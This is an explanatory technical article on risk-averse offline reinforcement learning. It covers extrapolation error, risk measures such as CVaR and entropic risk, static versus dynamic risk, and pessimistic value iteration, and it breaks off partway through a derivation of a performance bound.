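# Risk-averse offline reinforcement learning: conservative objectives and what they guarantee for policies learned from fixed datasets

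## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with repeated decisions. A program learns, usually by trial and error, which action to take in each situation to collect as much reward as possible over time. In offline reinforcement learning, the program must learn a rule for acting solely from a fixed record of someone else's decisions and their results. In risk-averse offline reinforcement learning, the rule must also keep bad outcomes rare or mild, in addition to doing well on average.

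Learning from a fixed dataset is useful in medicine. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, rule out treating patients with a partially trained policy, but doctors' past treatments of real patients can serve as data. A policy could also be trained on simulated patients, but Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that it is hard to build an accurate simulator when it must model human biology or psychology.

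### A dosing decision in symbols

A patient in intensive care has dangerously low blood pressure. Every four hours, a doctor chooses one of five doses, from none to high, of a drug that raises blood pressure. The patient's condition at that moment (blood pressure, heart rate, laboratory results, age) is the state, s, and the dose is the action, a. Each decision receives a numerical reward, r, which in this example is 1 when the patient leaves the unit alive and 0 at every other step.

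The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole stay. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The horizon is then roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 100 steps if γ is 0.99. If the number of decisions has a fixed limit H, the horizon is H.

A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of choosing each dose a in each state s. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest average return.

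The mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of starting in each state, the probability T(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, the reward function and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is a demanding assumption for a hospital, since the chart has to contain everything in the patient's history that affects what happens next.

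The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the average return from giving dose a in state s and following policy π from then on. Q-values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q^π(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over the next state s′ and the dose a′ that π picks there. So the value of a dose is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Suppose a high dose brings the patient to a stable state worth 0.9 with probability 0.7, and to an irregular heartbeat worth 0.4 with probability 0.3. If the immediate reward is 0, the Q-value is 0.99 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4), or about 0.74.

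For the best possible policy the average over a′ becomes a maximum:

Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q∗(s′, a′)]

Given Q∗, the best policy is to choose the action with the highest value in each state. Q-learning, the classic algorithm, starts from arbitrary estimates. It repeatedly computes a target from observed steps, using the right-hand side of this equation, and moves the estimate on the left towards that target.

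### The record and the people who made it

An offline learner receives a set of records (s, a, r, s′), one per decision. In a hospital dataset, for example, s is a patient's condition, a is the dose given, r is the reward, and s′ is the patient's condition four hours later. The policy that chose the actions is called the behaviour policy, μ. In a hospital, it is a mixture of many doctors' habits and the local protocol, and usually nobody can write it down exactly.

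Researchers first studied this problem as batch reinforcement learning. A standard method from that period is fitted Q iteration, which Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel combined with decision trees in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (2005). The method starts with a Q-function that is zero everywhere. In each round, it uses the previous round's Q-function to compute the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) for every record, then fits a new Q-function to those targets by regression. The first round therefore learns the immediate reward, the second the best return over two steps, and so on. Ernst and colleagues proved that the iteration converges for regression methods that predict a fixed weighted average of the targets, which neural networks do not do.

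In 2019 and 2020, deep-learning researchers replaced the trees with neural networks, ran into serious problems, and made those problems their main subject. The name also changed in this period, from "batch" to "offline" reinforcement learning. Levine and colleagues preferred "offline" because "batch" can also describe a learner that keeps collecting new batches of data.

### Why ordinary Q-learning fails on a fixed record

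The target in fitted Q iteration uses the maximum estimated value over all five doses in the next state, but the record includes only the dose the doctor gave. Some of the estimates for the other doses are based on very little data.

Suppose that in some next state all five doses are equally good, each worth 0.6, and that the estimates are off by up to 0.3 in either direction. The errors average zero, but the largest of the five estimates usually has a positive error. In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) calculated that for n equally good actions with independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the maximum is too high by ε(n−1)/(n+1) on average, before discounting. With five doses that is 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.2, so the target uses 0.8 on average instead of 0.6. In one of their experiments with a simulated robot, learned values often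 exceeded the correct ones by 10 or more, although no return could be higher than 1.

Values can be overestimated even without random noise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) prove a bound that holds for errors from any source. If m actions are equally good and the estimates are right on average but have a root-mean-square error of e, the highest estimate is too high by at least e/√(m−1). They also fitted curves to exact values at a limited set of states. A curve flexible enough to pass through every sample was less accurate between the samples than a stiffer one, and the overestimates grew.

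A hospital's records can have wide gaps. If doctors almost never gave the high dose to patients with a racing heart, the network estimates the value of that combination from other patients and other doses. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the result extrapolation error, meaning unrealistic values for combinations of state and action that the data do not contain. The most obvious cause is missing data. Another is that a few records give a distorted picture of where an action leads. A third is that training weights each record equally, so the fit is best for the actions that doctors chose often, which may not be the ones the new policy chooses.

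The Bellman update then carries the errors backwards in time. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, wrote this as an inequality. Let eₖ(s, a) be the total error of the estimate after round k, and δₖ(s, a) the new error made in that round's fit. Then

eₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ max over a′ of E[eₖ₋₁(s′, a′)]

The new error, δₖ, adds to the discounted largest error among the actions available next. For actions outside the data, δₖ is likely to be large because training never directly reduces it. If the fitting error were δ everywhere and in every round, the total error could reach δ/(1−γ), which is 100δ when γ is 0.99. An overestimated value for a dose that nobody gave on day three can therefore raise the estimated value of an ordinary dose on day one, and the policy will steer patients towards it.

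When a learner that can experiment overestimates an action's value, it tries the action, sees a poor result, and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates may even be useful in this setting, since they lead the learner to explore new places. A learner with only a fixed dataset cannot try the action, so the error stays.

In one experiment, two copies of the same algorithm were trained on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Only one copy controlled the robot, for a million steps, but both learned from the same data. The copy that never acted did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. In another experiment, the data came from an already trained expert. The learner soon began choosing actions that the expert would not have taken, because their extrapolated values were higher, and it failed to learn the task.

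Kumar and colleagues saw the same thing on another simulated robot with expert data, where the actual returns were negative while the estimated Q-values were very large and positive. A larger dataset did not fix the problem, even though it resembles overfitting, in which a model memorises a small sample. This is probably because more records of an expert's usual choices contain hardly anything about the unusual ones. Levine and colleagues describe a typical pattern they call "unlearning", in which performance first improves and then collapses as training continues. The problem also occurs in Atari video games, where *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that existing algorithms trained on data from a single behaviour policy did worse than that policy.

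Double Q-learning partly corrects the upward bias that comes from taking the maximum over estimated values. It keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to pick the action and the other to score it, so that an overestimate in the first set does not also inflate the score. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the common neural-network version as only partly removing the bias. A fixed dataset adds another difficulty because both sets of estimates must extrapolate over the same gaps in the data.

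This mismatch is called distribution shift. The new policy produces states and actions in different proportions from those in the data. Levine and colleagues explain that only the shift in actions causes errors during training, because the algorithm evaluates its Q-function only at states in the dataset. Once the policy is in use, the states shift as well. One unusual dose puts the patient in an unusual condition, where the policy is less reliable and another mistake is more likely. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that imitates correct decisions and has a small error rate on states like those in the data. The best possible bound on its mistakes grows with the square of the horizon H. If the policy could also be trained on the correct decisions for the states it reaches itself, the bound would grow only in proportion to H.

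Plain Q-learning can still work offline. Levine and colleagues mention a robot arm that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice improved it considerably. They also note that standard algorithms can do very well when the behaviour policy chose actions uniformly at random, because no action is then missing from the data. Medical records do not meet this condition, because doctors do not and should not choose doses at random.

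### Ignorance and chance

Suppose doctors have used two drugs for patients in the same condition. They have given the first to thousands of people, and it usually works well but in rare cases is disastrous. They have given the second to only two patients, and both did well. A learner that compares average results will prefer the second drug.

The doctors are uncertain how good the little-used drug is. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data and shrinks as data accumulate. They know very well how often the familiar drug has disastrous results, but not whether it will for the next patient. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the variation in outcomes that remains however much data there is. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who knows no Swahili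 may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as about how a coin will land, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

The line between chance and ignorance depends on what people measure. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that an extra measurement can separate cases whose differences previously looked like pure chance. If a blood test identified the patients whom the familiar drug harms, much of the drug's risk would turn out to have come from ignorance. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that the two-way split is too simple. Researchers have used "epistemic" for several different mathematical quantities, and some popular measures of epistemic uncertainty can be very inaccurate estimates of how much uncertainty more data would remove. The objection applies to any method that depends on such a measure.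 The rough distinction is good enough for the two drugs, provided it refers to the measurements in the record.

An offline learner cannot reduce either kind of uncertainty, since it can neither treat a third patient nor order a new test. It can only choose how to act under each. Where data are scarce, the usual approach is pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of actions with little data behind them. Where outcomes vary even though data are ample, the learner needs a risk measure, a way of scoring a whole range of outcomes that can give extra weight to the bad ones. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) observes that most offline methods maximise the average and so ignore this variation, and that the earlier methods which did consider it used separate techniques for ignorance and for chance. A learner with pessimism alone would avoid the drug with two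 patients, but it would keep prescribing the familiar one despite rare disasters, as long as the average was high enough.

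## What it means for a sequence of decisions to be risky

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) illustrates risk aversion with a choice between a sure 50 and a 5% chance of 1,000. Both are worth 50 on average, but most people take the sure 50. A risk measure reproduces that preference if it scores the sure 50 at 50 and the lottery at less. A higher score is better for rewards, but much of the finance literature scores losses and so reverses the signs.

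### Scoring a range of outcomes

The simplest risk-averse score subtracts a penalty for spread. If X is the return, the score is

E[X] − λ Var(X)

where the variance, Var(X), is the average squared distance from the mean and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The trouble is that variance counts good surprises as well as bad ones. Take the intensive-care patient again, with a return of 1 for survival and 0 for death, and ignore discounting. Suppose the patient will certainly die untreated, and a treatment with no side effects saves one patient in five. Its average return is 0.2 and its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With λ = 2 it scores 0.2 − 0.32 = −0.12, while doing nothing scores 0. The variance penalty rejects a treatment that can never leave the patient worse off. The same thing happens whenever a chance p of gaining an amount g satisfies λ(1−p)g > 1.

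Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks only at the bad end. At level α it is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes, so for 100 equally likely returns, CVaR at level 0.1 is the average of the lowest ten. At α = 1 it equals the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome. Algorithms usually work with this formula:

CVaR_α(X) = max over b of { b − (1/α) E[max(b − X, 0)] }

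The shortfall, max(b − X, 0), is the amount by which the return misses a threshold b. Raising b slightly increases the first term, but also increases the expected shortfall in proportion to the probability of missing b. The two effects balance when a fraction α of the outcomes lies below b, so the best b is the boundary of the worst fraction α. This boundary is also a risk measure, called value at risk (VaR), which ignores how bad the outcomes below it are.

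Entropic risk uses an exponential:

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)]

When β is above 0, low returns make exp(−βX) large, so they dominate the average. For small β, the score is close to E[X] − (β/2) Var(X), so β/2 corresponds to λ. The score doesn't share the variance penalty's flaw, though. With β = 4, the treatment that saves one patient in five scores about 0.055, which is better than doing nothing.

Both CVaR and entropic risk belong to a family called the optimized certainty equivalent (OCE), which Ben-Tal and Teboulle (2007), in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, had first introduced in 1986. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that someone would accept in exchange for a gamble. The OCE is

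OCE(X) = max over b of { b + E[u(X − b)] }

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz interpret b as the amount a person consumes today out of an uncertain income X. The person receives the rest, X − b, later and values it with the utility function u. The OCE is the highest present value of the income that the person can achieve by choosing b. The function u never decreases, is zero at zero and is concave, so a loss lowers utility at least as much as an equal gain raises it. Each choice of u gives a different measure.

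| Measure | Score of a return X | Utility u(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | E[X] | t |
| Variance penalty | E[X] − λ Var(X), provided X is never more than 1/(2λ) above its mean | t − λt² up to t = 1/(2λ), then constant at 1/(4λ) |
| CVaR | Average of the worst fraction α | min(t/α, 0) |
| Entropic risk | −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)] | (1 − exp(−βt))/β |

The OCE equals the variance penalty only if no outcome exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ). The parabola t − λt² falls beyond t = 1/(2λ), but a utility function cannot decrease, so the OCE version stays flat from there. In the treatment example, 1/(2λ) is 0.25 and survival lies 0.8 above the mean. The OCE of the treatment is therefore about 0.03, compared with −0.12 under the plain variance penalty, and the treatment is preferred.

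If the return in this example is 1 for survival and 0 for death, neither CVaR, entropic risk nor expected return ever ranks a policy above one with a higher chance of survival. Risk aversion can change the choice of treatment only when the return also depends on something else, such as complications or time on a ventilator.

### Coherence and the worst reweighting

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk ought to have, and called a measure with all four coherent. For rewards they amount to the following:

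- Monotonicity: if X is at least as large as Y whatever happens, X scores at least as high.
- Translation invariance: adding a sure amount c to every outcome adds c to the score.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every outcome doubles the score.
- Superadditivity: two gambles together score at least as high as the sum of their separate scores, since bad luck in one may meet good luck in the other.

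CVaR has all four properties. The variance penalty violates monotonicity, as the treatment example showed, and VaR violates superadditivity. Suppose two independent machines each have a 4% chance of breaking down, with a loss of 100 per breakdown. At level 0.05, each machine's VaR is 0 because its chance of breaking down is below 5%. The chance that at least one breaks down is 7.84%, so the pair's VaR is −100.

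Entropic risk is monotone but not homogeneous, and belongs to the wider class of convex risk measures. Whether the lack of homogeneity is a defect depends on the application, but it ties β to the unit of reward. A hospital that switches from counting years of life to counting months must divide β by 12 to keep the same preferences, while the α in CVaR can stay the same.

Coherent measures have a second description, the dual form. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, state it as a theorem which, apart from a technical continuity condition, covers every coherent measure. In terms of rewards it reads

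score(X) = min over Q in a set 𝒬 of E_Q[X]

Each Q reweights the outcomes by assigning them different probabilities. The score is the average return under the least favourable reweighting in the set, and the choice of set determines the risk measure. For CVaR, the set contains every reweighting that multiplies the probability of each outcome by at most 1/α. At α = 0.1, no outcome can become more than ten times as likely as it really is, so the least favourable reweighting puts all the probability on the worst tenth of outcomes. The CVaR is the average return over that tenth.

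For entropic risk, the minimum is over all reweightings that give no probability to impossible events, with a penalty for differing from the true probabilities. The penalty is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A larger β shrinks the penalty and makes the score more cautious.

The dual form can also describe someone who doubts the probabilities. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, Föllmer and Weber connect the convexity of a risk measure with aversion to model risk, the danger that the assumed probabilities are wrong. The same mathematics applies to risk under known probabilities and to uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, so some offline algorithms can treat the two together.

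### One total or one step at a time

A policy produces a sequence of rewards, and there are two natural ways to apply a risk measure ρ to it. Static risk adds up the rewards first and applies the measure once:

ρ(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)

Dynamic risk starts at the last step and works backwards, applying the measure again at every step to the value of what comes next:

ρ(r₁ + ρ(r₂ + ρ(r₃ + …)))

The two are equal for an ordinary average but can differ greatly for CVaR. Suppose two independent steps each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The total is 2 with probability 0.81, 1 with probability 0.18 and 0 with probability 0.01. The worst tenth of outcomes combines the 0.01 probability of a total of 0 with 0.09 of the probability of a total of 1, so static CVaR at level 0.1 is (0.01 × 0 + 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = 0.9.

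Dynamic CVaR is calculated backward from the last step. Just before the second step, the worst tenth of outcomes is the tenth in which that step pays 0, so its CVaR is 0. The total at the first step is then that step's reward plus 0, and its worst tenth is again the tenth that pays 0. Dynamic CVaR is therefore 0, although the chance of receiving nothing from both steps is only 1%.

The gap between static and dynamic CVaR comes from how much reweighting each allows in the dual form. The static calculation can make the double failure at most ten times as likely, raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.1. The dynamic calculation allows a factor of ten at each step, so both failures can become certain, which multiplies the probability of the pair by 100. The factors keep multiplying as steps are added. Over ten steps of the same kind, static CVaR is about 7.15 out of a possible 10, and dynamic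 CVaR is still 0.

Dynamic CVaR can be higher than static CVaR, so it is not a safe lower bound. *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) gives an example in which a fair coin toss halfway through a gamble reveals which of two payoff distributions applies. After heads, the gamble pays 0 with probability 0.006, 2.5 with probability 0.02, and otherwise 10. After tails, it pays 0 with probability 0.009 and otherwise 10. At level 0.01, CVaR is (0.004 × 2.5)/0.01 = 1 after heads and (0.001 × 10)/0.01 = 1 after tails, so dynamic CVaR is also 1. But before the toss, the worst hundredth of all outcomes consists of zeros (probability 0.0075) and payments of 2.5 (probability 0.0025), so static CVaR is (0.0025 × 2.5)/0.01 = 0.625.

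Suppose someone could exchange this gamble for a sure 0.8. The exchange is a good idea before the toss, when the gamble's static CVaR is 0.625, but a bad idea after it, when the CVaR is 1 whichever way the coin lands. This problem is called time inconsistency. A plan that is best when judged today can be wrong when judged tomorrow by the same measure at the same level, even if tomorrow's judgment would be the same whatever happens in between.

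Entropic risk avoids this when rewards are not discounted. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the risk can be calculated one step at a time without changing the result. In the two-step example with β = 1, the static and dynamic scores are both about 1.68. With discounting, the two versions differ. The best policy under static entropic risk acts as if β were multiplied by γ at each step, so it becomes less cautious over time, while the dynamic version keeps β fixed.

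### Why past rewards matter, and the running budget

A learner that maximizes expected return can ignore the rewards it has already collected, since they add the same amount to every option. Under static CVaR, those rewards can change which option is best. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a two-step problem. The first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the learner does. At the second step, the learner chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble that yields 1.5 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise.

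A policy that always takes the sure payment and one that always gambles both have a CVaR of 0.5 at level 0.25. A policy that gambles after a first reward of 0 and takes the sure payment after a first reward of 1 reaches 0.75. After a first reward of 0, the sure payment would leave the total at 0.5, which is in the worst quarter of outcomes, and only the gamble could bring it higher. After a first reward of 1, the sure payment brings the total to 1.5, while a failed gamble would leave it at 1.

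Since the state at the second step is the same in both cases, a policy that sees only the state cannot make this distinction. It would have to remember the whole history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Fortunately, a single extra number is enough. Bäuerle and Ott had found this for CVaR in 2011, and Wang and colleagues extended it to every OCE. The learner starts with a budget b and subtracts each reward as it arrives:

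b_{h+1} = b_h − r_h

The policy takes the state and the remaining budget as input. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is u(total return − initial budget). Maximising the average of this final reward is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, with a Bellman equation and an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and remaining budget.

The proof takes only a few lines. The best static OCE is a maximum over policies of a maximum over b. Two maxima can trade places, so it is also

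max over b of { b + max over policies of E[u(total return − b)] }

The inner maximization is the ordinary problem with starting budget b. The learner solves it for every b, then picks the b with the highest overall score.

In the two-step problem the best starting budget is 1.5. If the first reward is 0, the remaining budget is 1.5. The sure payment falls short of it by 1, while the gamble falls short by 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 on average, so the learner gambles. If the first reward is 1, the remaining budget is 0.5. The sure payment meets it exactly, while the gamble falls short by 0.125 on average, so the learner takes the sure payment. The average shortfall over both cases is 0.1875, and the score is 1.5 − 0.1875/0.25 = 0.75.

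Wang and colleagues trained neural-network policies on this problem. The policies' performance first leveled off at that of the best rule without a budget, after about 2,000 steps, and reached the true optimum only after about 8,000. The simpler rules may be easier to find, so a learner that stops early could end up with one of them.

With discounted rewards, the policy must also depend on the current discount, γ^t. Moghimi and Ku (2026), in *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures*, track both this discount and the discounted reward so far. They use spectral risk measures, which average all outcomes with weights that never increase from the worst to the best. Examples include CVaR and a weighted mixture of CVaR and the ordinary average.

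The budget enlarges the state space, and because it can take any value in a range, a program has to round it or use a function that generalises across values. But the rule for updating the budget is known exactly, so an offline learner can compute it along each recorded episode from the logged rewards, for any starting value, without new data.

### Tracking a risk level instead

For years many researchers preferred to use a risk level as the extra number instead of a budget. The budget can be any real number, but a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to divide into a grid. In the coin-toss gamble, the static CVaR at level 0.01 is also an average of two later CVaRs, at adjusted levels of 0.011 after heads and 0.009 after tails. The worst 1.1% of outcomes after heads average about 1.14, and the worst 0.9% after tails average 0. Reweighting the probabilities of heads and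 tails to 0.55 and 0.45 gives 0.55 × 1.14 + 0.45 × 0 ≈ 0.625, the correct static value.

The static CVaR of a fixed policy is the lowest average of the next states' CVaRs over all allowed reweightings of those states, where multiplying a state's probability by ξ also multiplies the risk level there by ξ. In 2015 Chow and colleagues used this to develop a method for finding the best policy, which chooses the best action separately for each state and risk level. Several later algorithms built on their method.

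Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the method can fail no matter how fine the grid is. Their counterexample has only one decision and two equally likely starting states. In one state, the reward is always 10. In the other, the learner chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. At level 0.5, the sure 0 gives a CVaR of 0 and the gamble gives −14, so the best achievable value is 0, but the method returns 4.

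The error is that the method finds the reweighting first and lets the action adapt to it, which gives the learner an advantage it does not have in reality. The true problem is to choose a policy first and then find the worst reweighting for that policy. The order matters because a maximum and a minimum cannot in general be swapped, whereas the two maxima in the budget method can. Hau and colleagues point out that their result does not affect methods that track accumulated reward.

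Hau and colleagues also examined entropic value at risk (EVaR) and VaR. EVaR is the lowest average return under any reweighting whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities is at most −log α. A step-by-step formula for EVaR that Ni and Lai published in 2022 gives wrong values even for a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues found a formula that is correct for a fixed policy, but it too fails when the aim is to find the best policy. VaR decomposes correctly for both tasks. Its formula has a maximum over risk levels where CVaR has a minimum, and swapping that maximum with the maximum over policies doesn't change the result. VaR is therefore easier to optimise in this way than the coherent measures, although it is not coherent itself.

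Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the CVaR failure to the evaluation of policies whose actions depend on the risk level. The method can overestimate such a policy's true static CVaR but never underestimates it, so its errors are always optimistic. Godbout and Durand also constructed a problem in which no single policy of this kind is best for every starting risk level. A better algorithm cannot fix this, and they advise training a separate policy for the risk level that matters.

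### Choosing between static and dynamic risk

The main argument for dynamic risk is that it keeps the structure of ordinary reinforcement learning. The average in the Bellman equation gives way to the risk measure:

Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ ρ(max over a′ of Q∗(s′, a′))

Here ρ applies to the randomness in the next state s′. Bäuerle and Glauner proved that, under suitable conditions, an optimal policy exists that depends only on the current state, and that for coherent measures over an infinite horizon the same rule can be used at every step. The policy doesn't need to track a budget, and the objective is consistent over time, because a policy's score at admission is computed from its later scores. They also show that dynamic risk with a coherent measure is equivalent to planning for the worst case when the transition probabilities are uncertain and may turn unfavourable again at every step.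 Dynamic risk is the right objective when that is the actual concern.

The final number from a dynamic risk measure is hard to interpret. In the two-step example, a dynamic CVaR of 0 does not translate into a statement about the worst tenth of episodes. The meaning of the level α also changes with the time between decisions. If doctors reviewed a dose every two hours instead of every four, the same α would apply twice as often, and the policy would usually become more cautious even though nothing about the patient had changed. Wang and colleagues add that dynamic risk can be too cautious in some problems and too bold in others, and the two CVaR examples above support this.

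Static risk can measure how the worst-off tenth of patients fare over their whole hospital stay, which a hospital might want to know. Moghimi and Ku make a similar case for it, since it limits bad outcomes over a whole episode instead of assuming that the worst can happen at every step. However, the resulting policy depends on the past. Two patients in the same condition may receive different treatments because one had a better first week, and the one who had the worse week may get the riskier treatment. Doctors could find this difference hard to defend.

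Static CVaR also stops distinguishing good actions from bad ones once the rewards so far have used up the budget, if later rewards cannot be negative, because every action then has a shortfall of zero. Moghimi and Ku restore the distinction by mixing in some of the ordinary average.

In *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) regard the two formulations as not directly comparable and the choice between them as dependent on the application. In *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give offline algorithms for each formulation, with bounds on the data they need.

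Many practical algorithms learn the distribution of future returns and, in each state, choose the action whose distribution has the best CVaR at a fixed level. This is easy to program, and several offline methods do it, but a good CVaR for the remaining return in each state does not guarantee a good CVaR for the whole episode. Moghimi and Ku explain that the resulting policy may not be best for either static or dynamic risk.

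## Pessimism about poorly covered actions, and what it guarantees

Most of the theory of pessimism uses no risk measure. The aim is the highest average return, and the only reason for caution is a shortage of data.

### One well-tested treatment and a hundred others

Suppose a hospital has given one treatment to 10,000 patients, of whom 60% recovered, and has tried 100 other treatments on one patient each. Each of these other treatments has a true success rate of 50%, but the hospital doesn't know that. About 50 of them will have a perfect record because their only patient recovered. A rule that picks the treatment with the best observed average will almost certainly pick one of these (the chance that none of the 100 patients recovers is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰), and the recovery rate will fall from 60% to 50%.

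In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this a spurious correlation. It is the same upward bias that ordinary Q-learning gets from taking the maximum over noisy estimates. More data on the good treatment does not help. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) prove that for every dataset size from 500 records upwards, there is a problem where about nine in ten records come from the best action and the rule still loses almost 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

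A lower confidence bound prevents this. The hospital subtracts a penalty Γ(a) from the observed average of each treatment a, large enough that the result very probably lies below the true success rate. With A treatments and N(a) patients on treatment a, Rashidinejad and colleagues use

Γ(a) = √( ln(2A/δ) / (2N(a)) )

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of independent outcomes between 0 and 1 is from its true value. With probability at least 1 − δ, every observed average is within its penalty of the true value. For 101 treatments and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.02 for the well-tested treatment and 2.04 for each of the others. The lower confidence bounds are 0.58 for the well-tested treatment and −1.04 for a treatment with one success, so the hospital keeps the well-tested one. Another treatment that succeeded every time would need 24 attempts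 to overtake it.

Learners that can experiment often do the reverse and add the penalty as a bonus, to encourage exploration.

A short argument limits what the pessimistic rule can lose. Let q(a) be the true success rate, q̂(a) the observed one, a∗ the best treatment and â the one with the highest lower confidence bound. If every average is within its penalty of the truth, then

q(a∗) − q(â) ≤ q(a∗) − [q̂(â) − Γ(â)] ≤ q(a∗) − [q̂(a∗) − Γ(a∗)] ≤ 2Γ(a∗)

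The first step holds because the lower confidence bound of â is below its true rate, the second because â has the highest lower bound, and the third because q̂(a∗) is at most Γ(a∗) below q(a∗). Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe this guarantee as a folklore result whose origin they could not trace. In the example, it limits the loss to 0.04. The penalties of the hundred other treatments do not appear in the limit, although their number slightly raises every penalty through the logarithm.

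If one of the hundred poorly tested treatments cured 95% of patients, the pessimistic rule would miss it. The limit on the rule's shortfall would be 2 × 2.04 = 4.08, which is uninformative because two success rates can't differ by more than 1. But the argument works with any treatment in place of a∗, so the rule still does nearly as well as the best of the well-tested treatments.

### Pessimistic value iteration

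Jin and colleagues extended the idea to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, handles episodes of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It sets the value after the last step, V̂_{H+1}, to zero and works backwards from step H to step 1. At each step h it does the following:

1. Estimation: for every state s and action a, it estimates the average of r + V̂_{h+1}(s′) from the records. With few states, this is the plain average over the matching records.
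2. Uncertainty: it computes a penalty Γ_h(s, a) for the error in that estimate.
3. Pessimism: it subtracts the penalty from the estimate.
4. Truncation: it raises negative results to 0 and lowers any result above H − h + 1, the most reward that the remaining steps can pay. The outcome is Q̂_h(s, a).
5. Optimisation: in each state, it picks the action with the highest Q̂_h.
6. Evaluation: it records that highest value as V̂_h(s) and moves to the step before.

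The output is a rule for each of the H steps. The penalties must satisfy one condition: with probability at least 1 − δ, they are at least as large as the estimation errors for all states, actions and steps at once. When there are S states and A actions, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a version with the penalty

Γ_h(s, a) = c H ln(HSA/δ) / √n

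where c is a constant and n is the number of records with that state and action at step h. The factor H is there because the value of the next state can be nearly that large. If there are no such records, the formula uses n = 1. The penalty is then usually larger than any possible return, and truncation sets the action's value to 0.

The penalties also propagate backwards through the episode. If the hospital has hardly any records of how to treat some unusual condition, V̂ is low for that condition, and a dose that often leads to it gets a low value too. Ordinary Q-learning propagates overestimates backwards in the same way.

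### Deriving the bound

Suppose the penalties do cover the errors. Define the gap g_h(s, a) as the amount by which Q̂_h(s, a) falls below the true average of r + V̂_{h+1}(s′). The estimate was off by at most Γ_h in either direction before the algorithm subtracted Γ_h, so

0 ≤ g_h(s, a) ≤ 2Γ_h(s, a)

Truncation cannot break either inequality, since the true average already lies between 0 and H − h + 1.

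Let U_h(s) be the true value of the learned policy from step h onwards. If a is the action this policy takes in state s, then

V̂_h(s) − U_h(s) = −g_h(s, a) + E[V̂_{h+1}(s′) − U_{h+1}(s′)]

The difference V̂ − U is zero after the last step, and each step back subtracts a gap that is never negative. So V̂₁ is at most U₁, which means the learned policy is at least as good as the algorithm estimates.

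Now compare the estimate with the best policy's value, V∗. The algorithm chose the action with the highest Q̂_h, so V̂_h(s) is at least Q̂_h(s, a∗), where a∗ is the best policy's action. Therefore

V∗_h(s) − V̂_h(s) ≤ g_h(s, a∗) + E[V∗_{h+1}(s′) − V̂_{h+1}(s′)]

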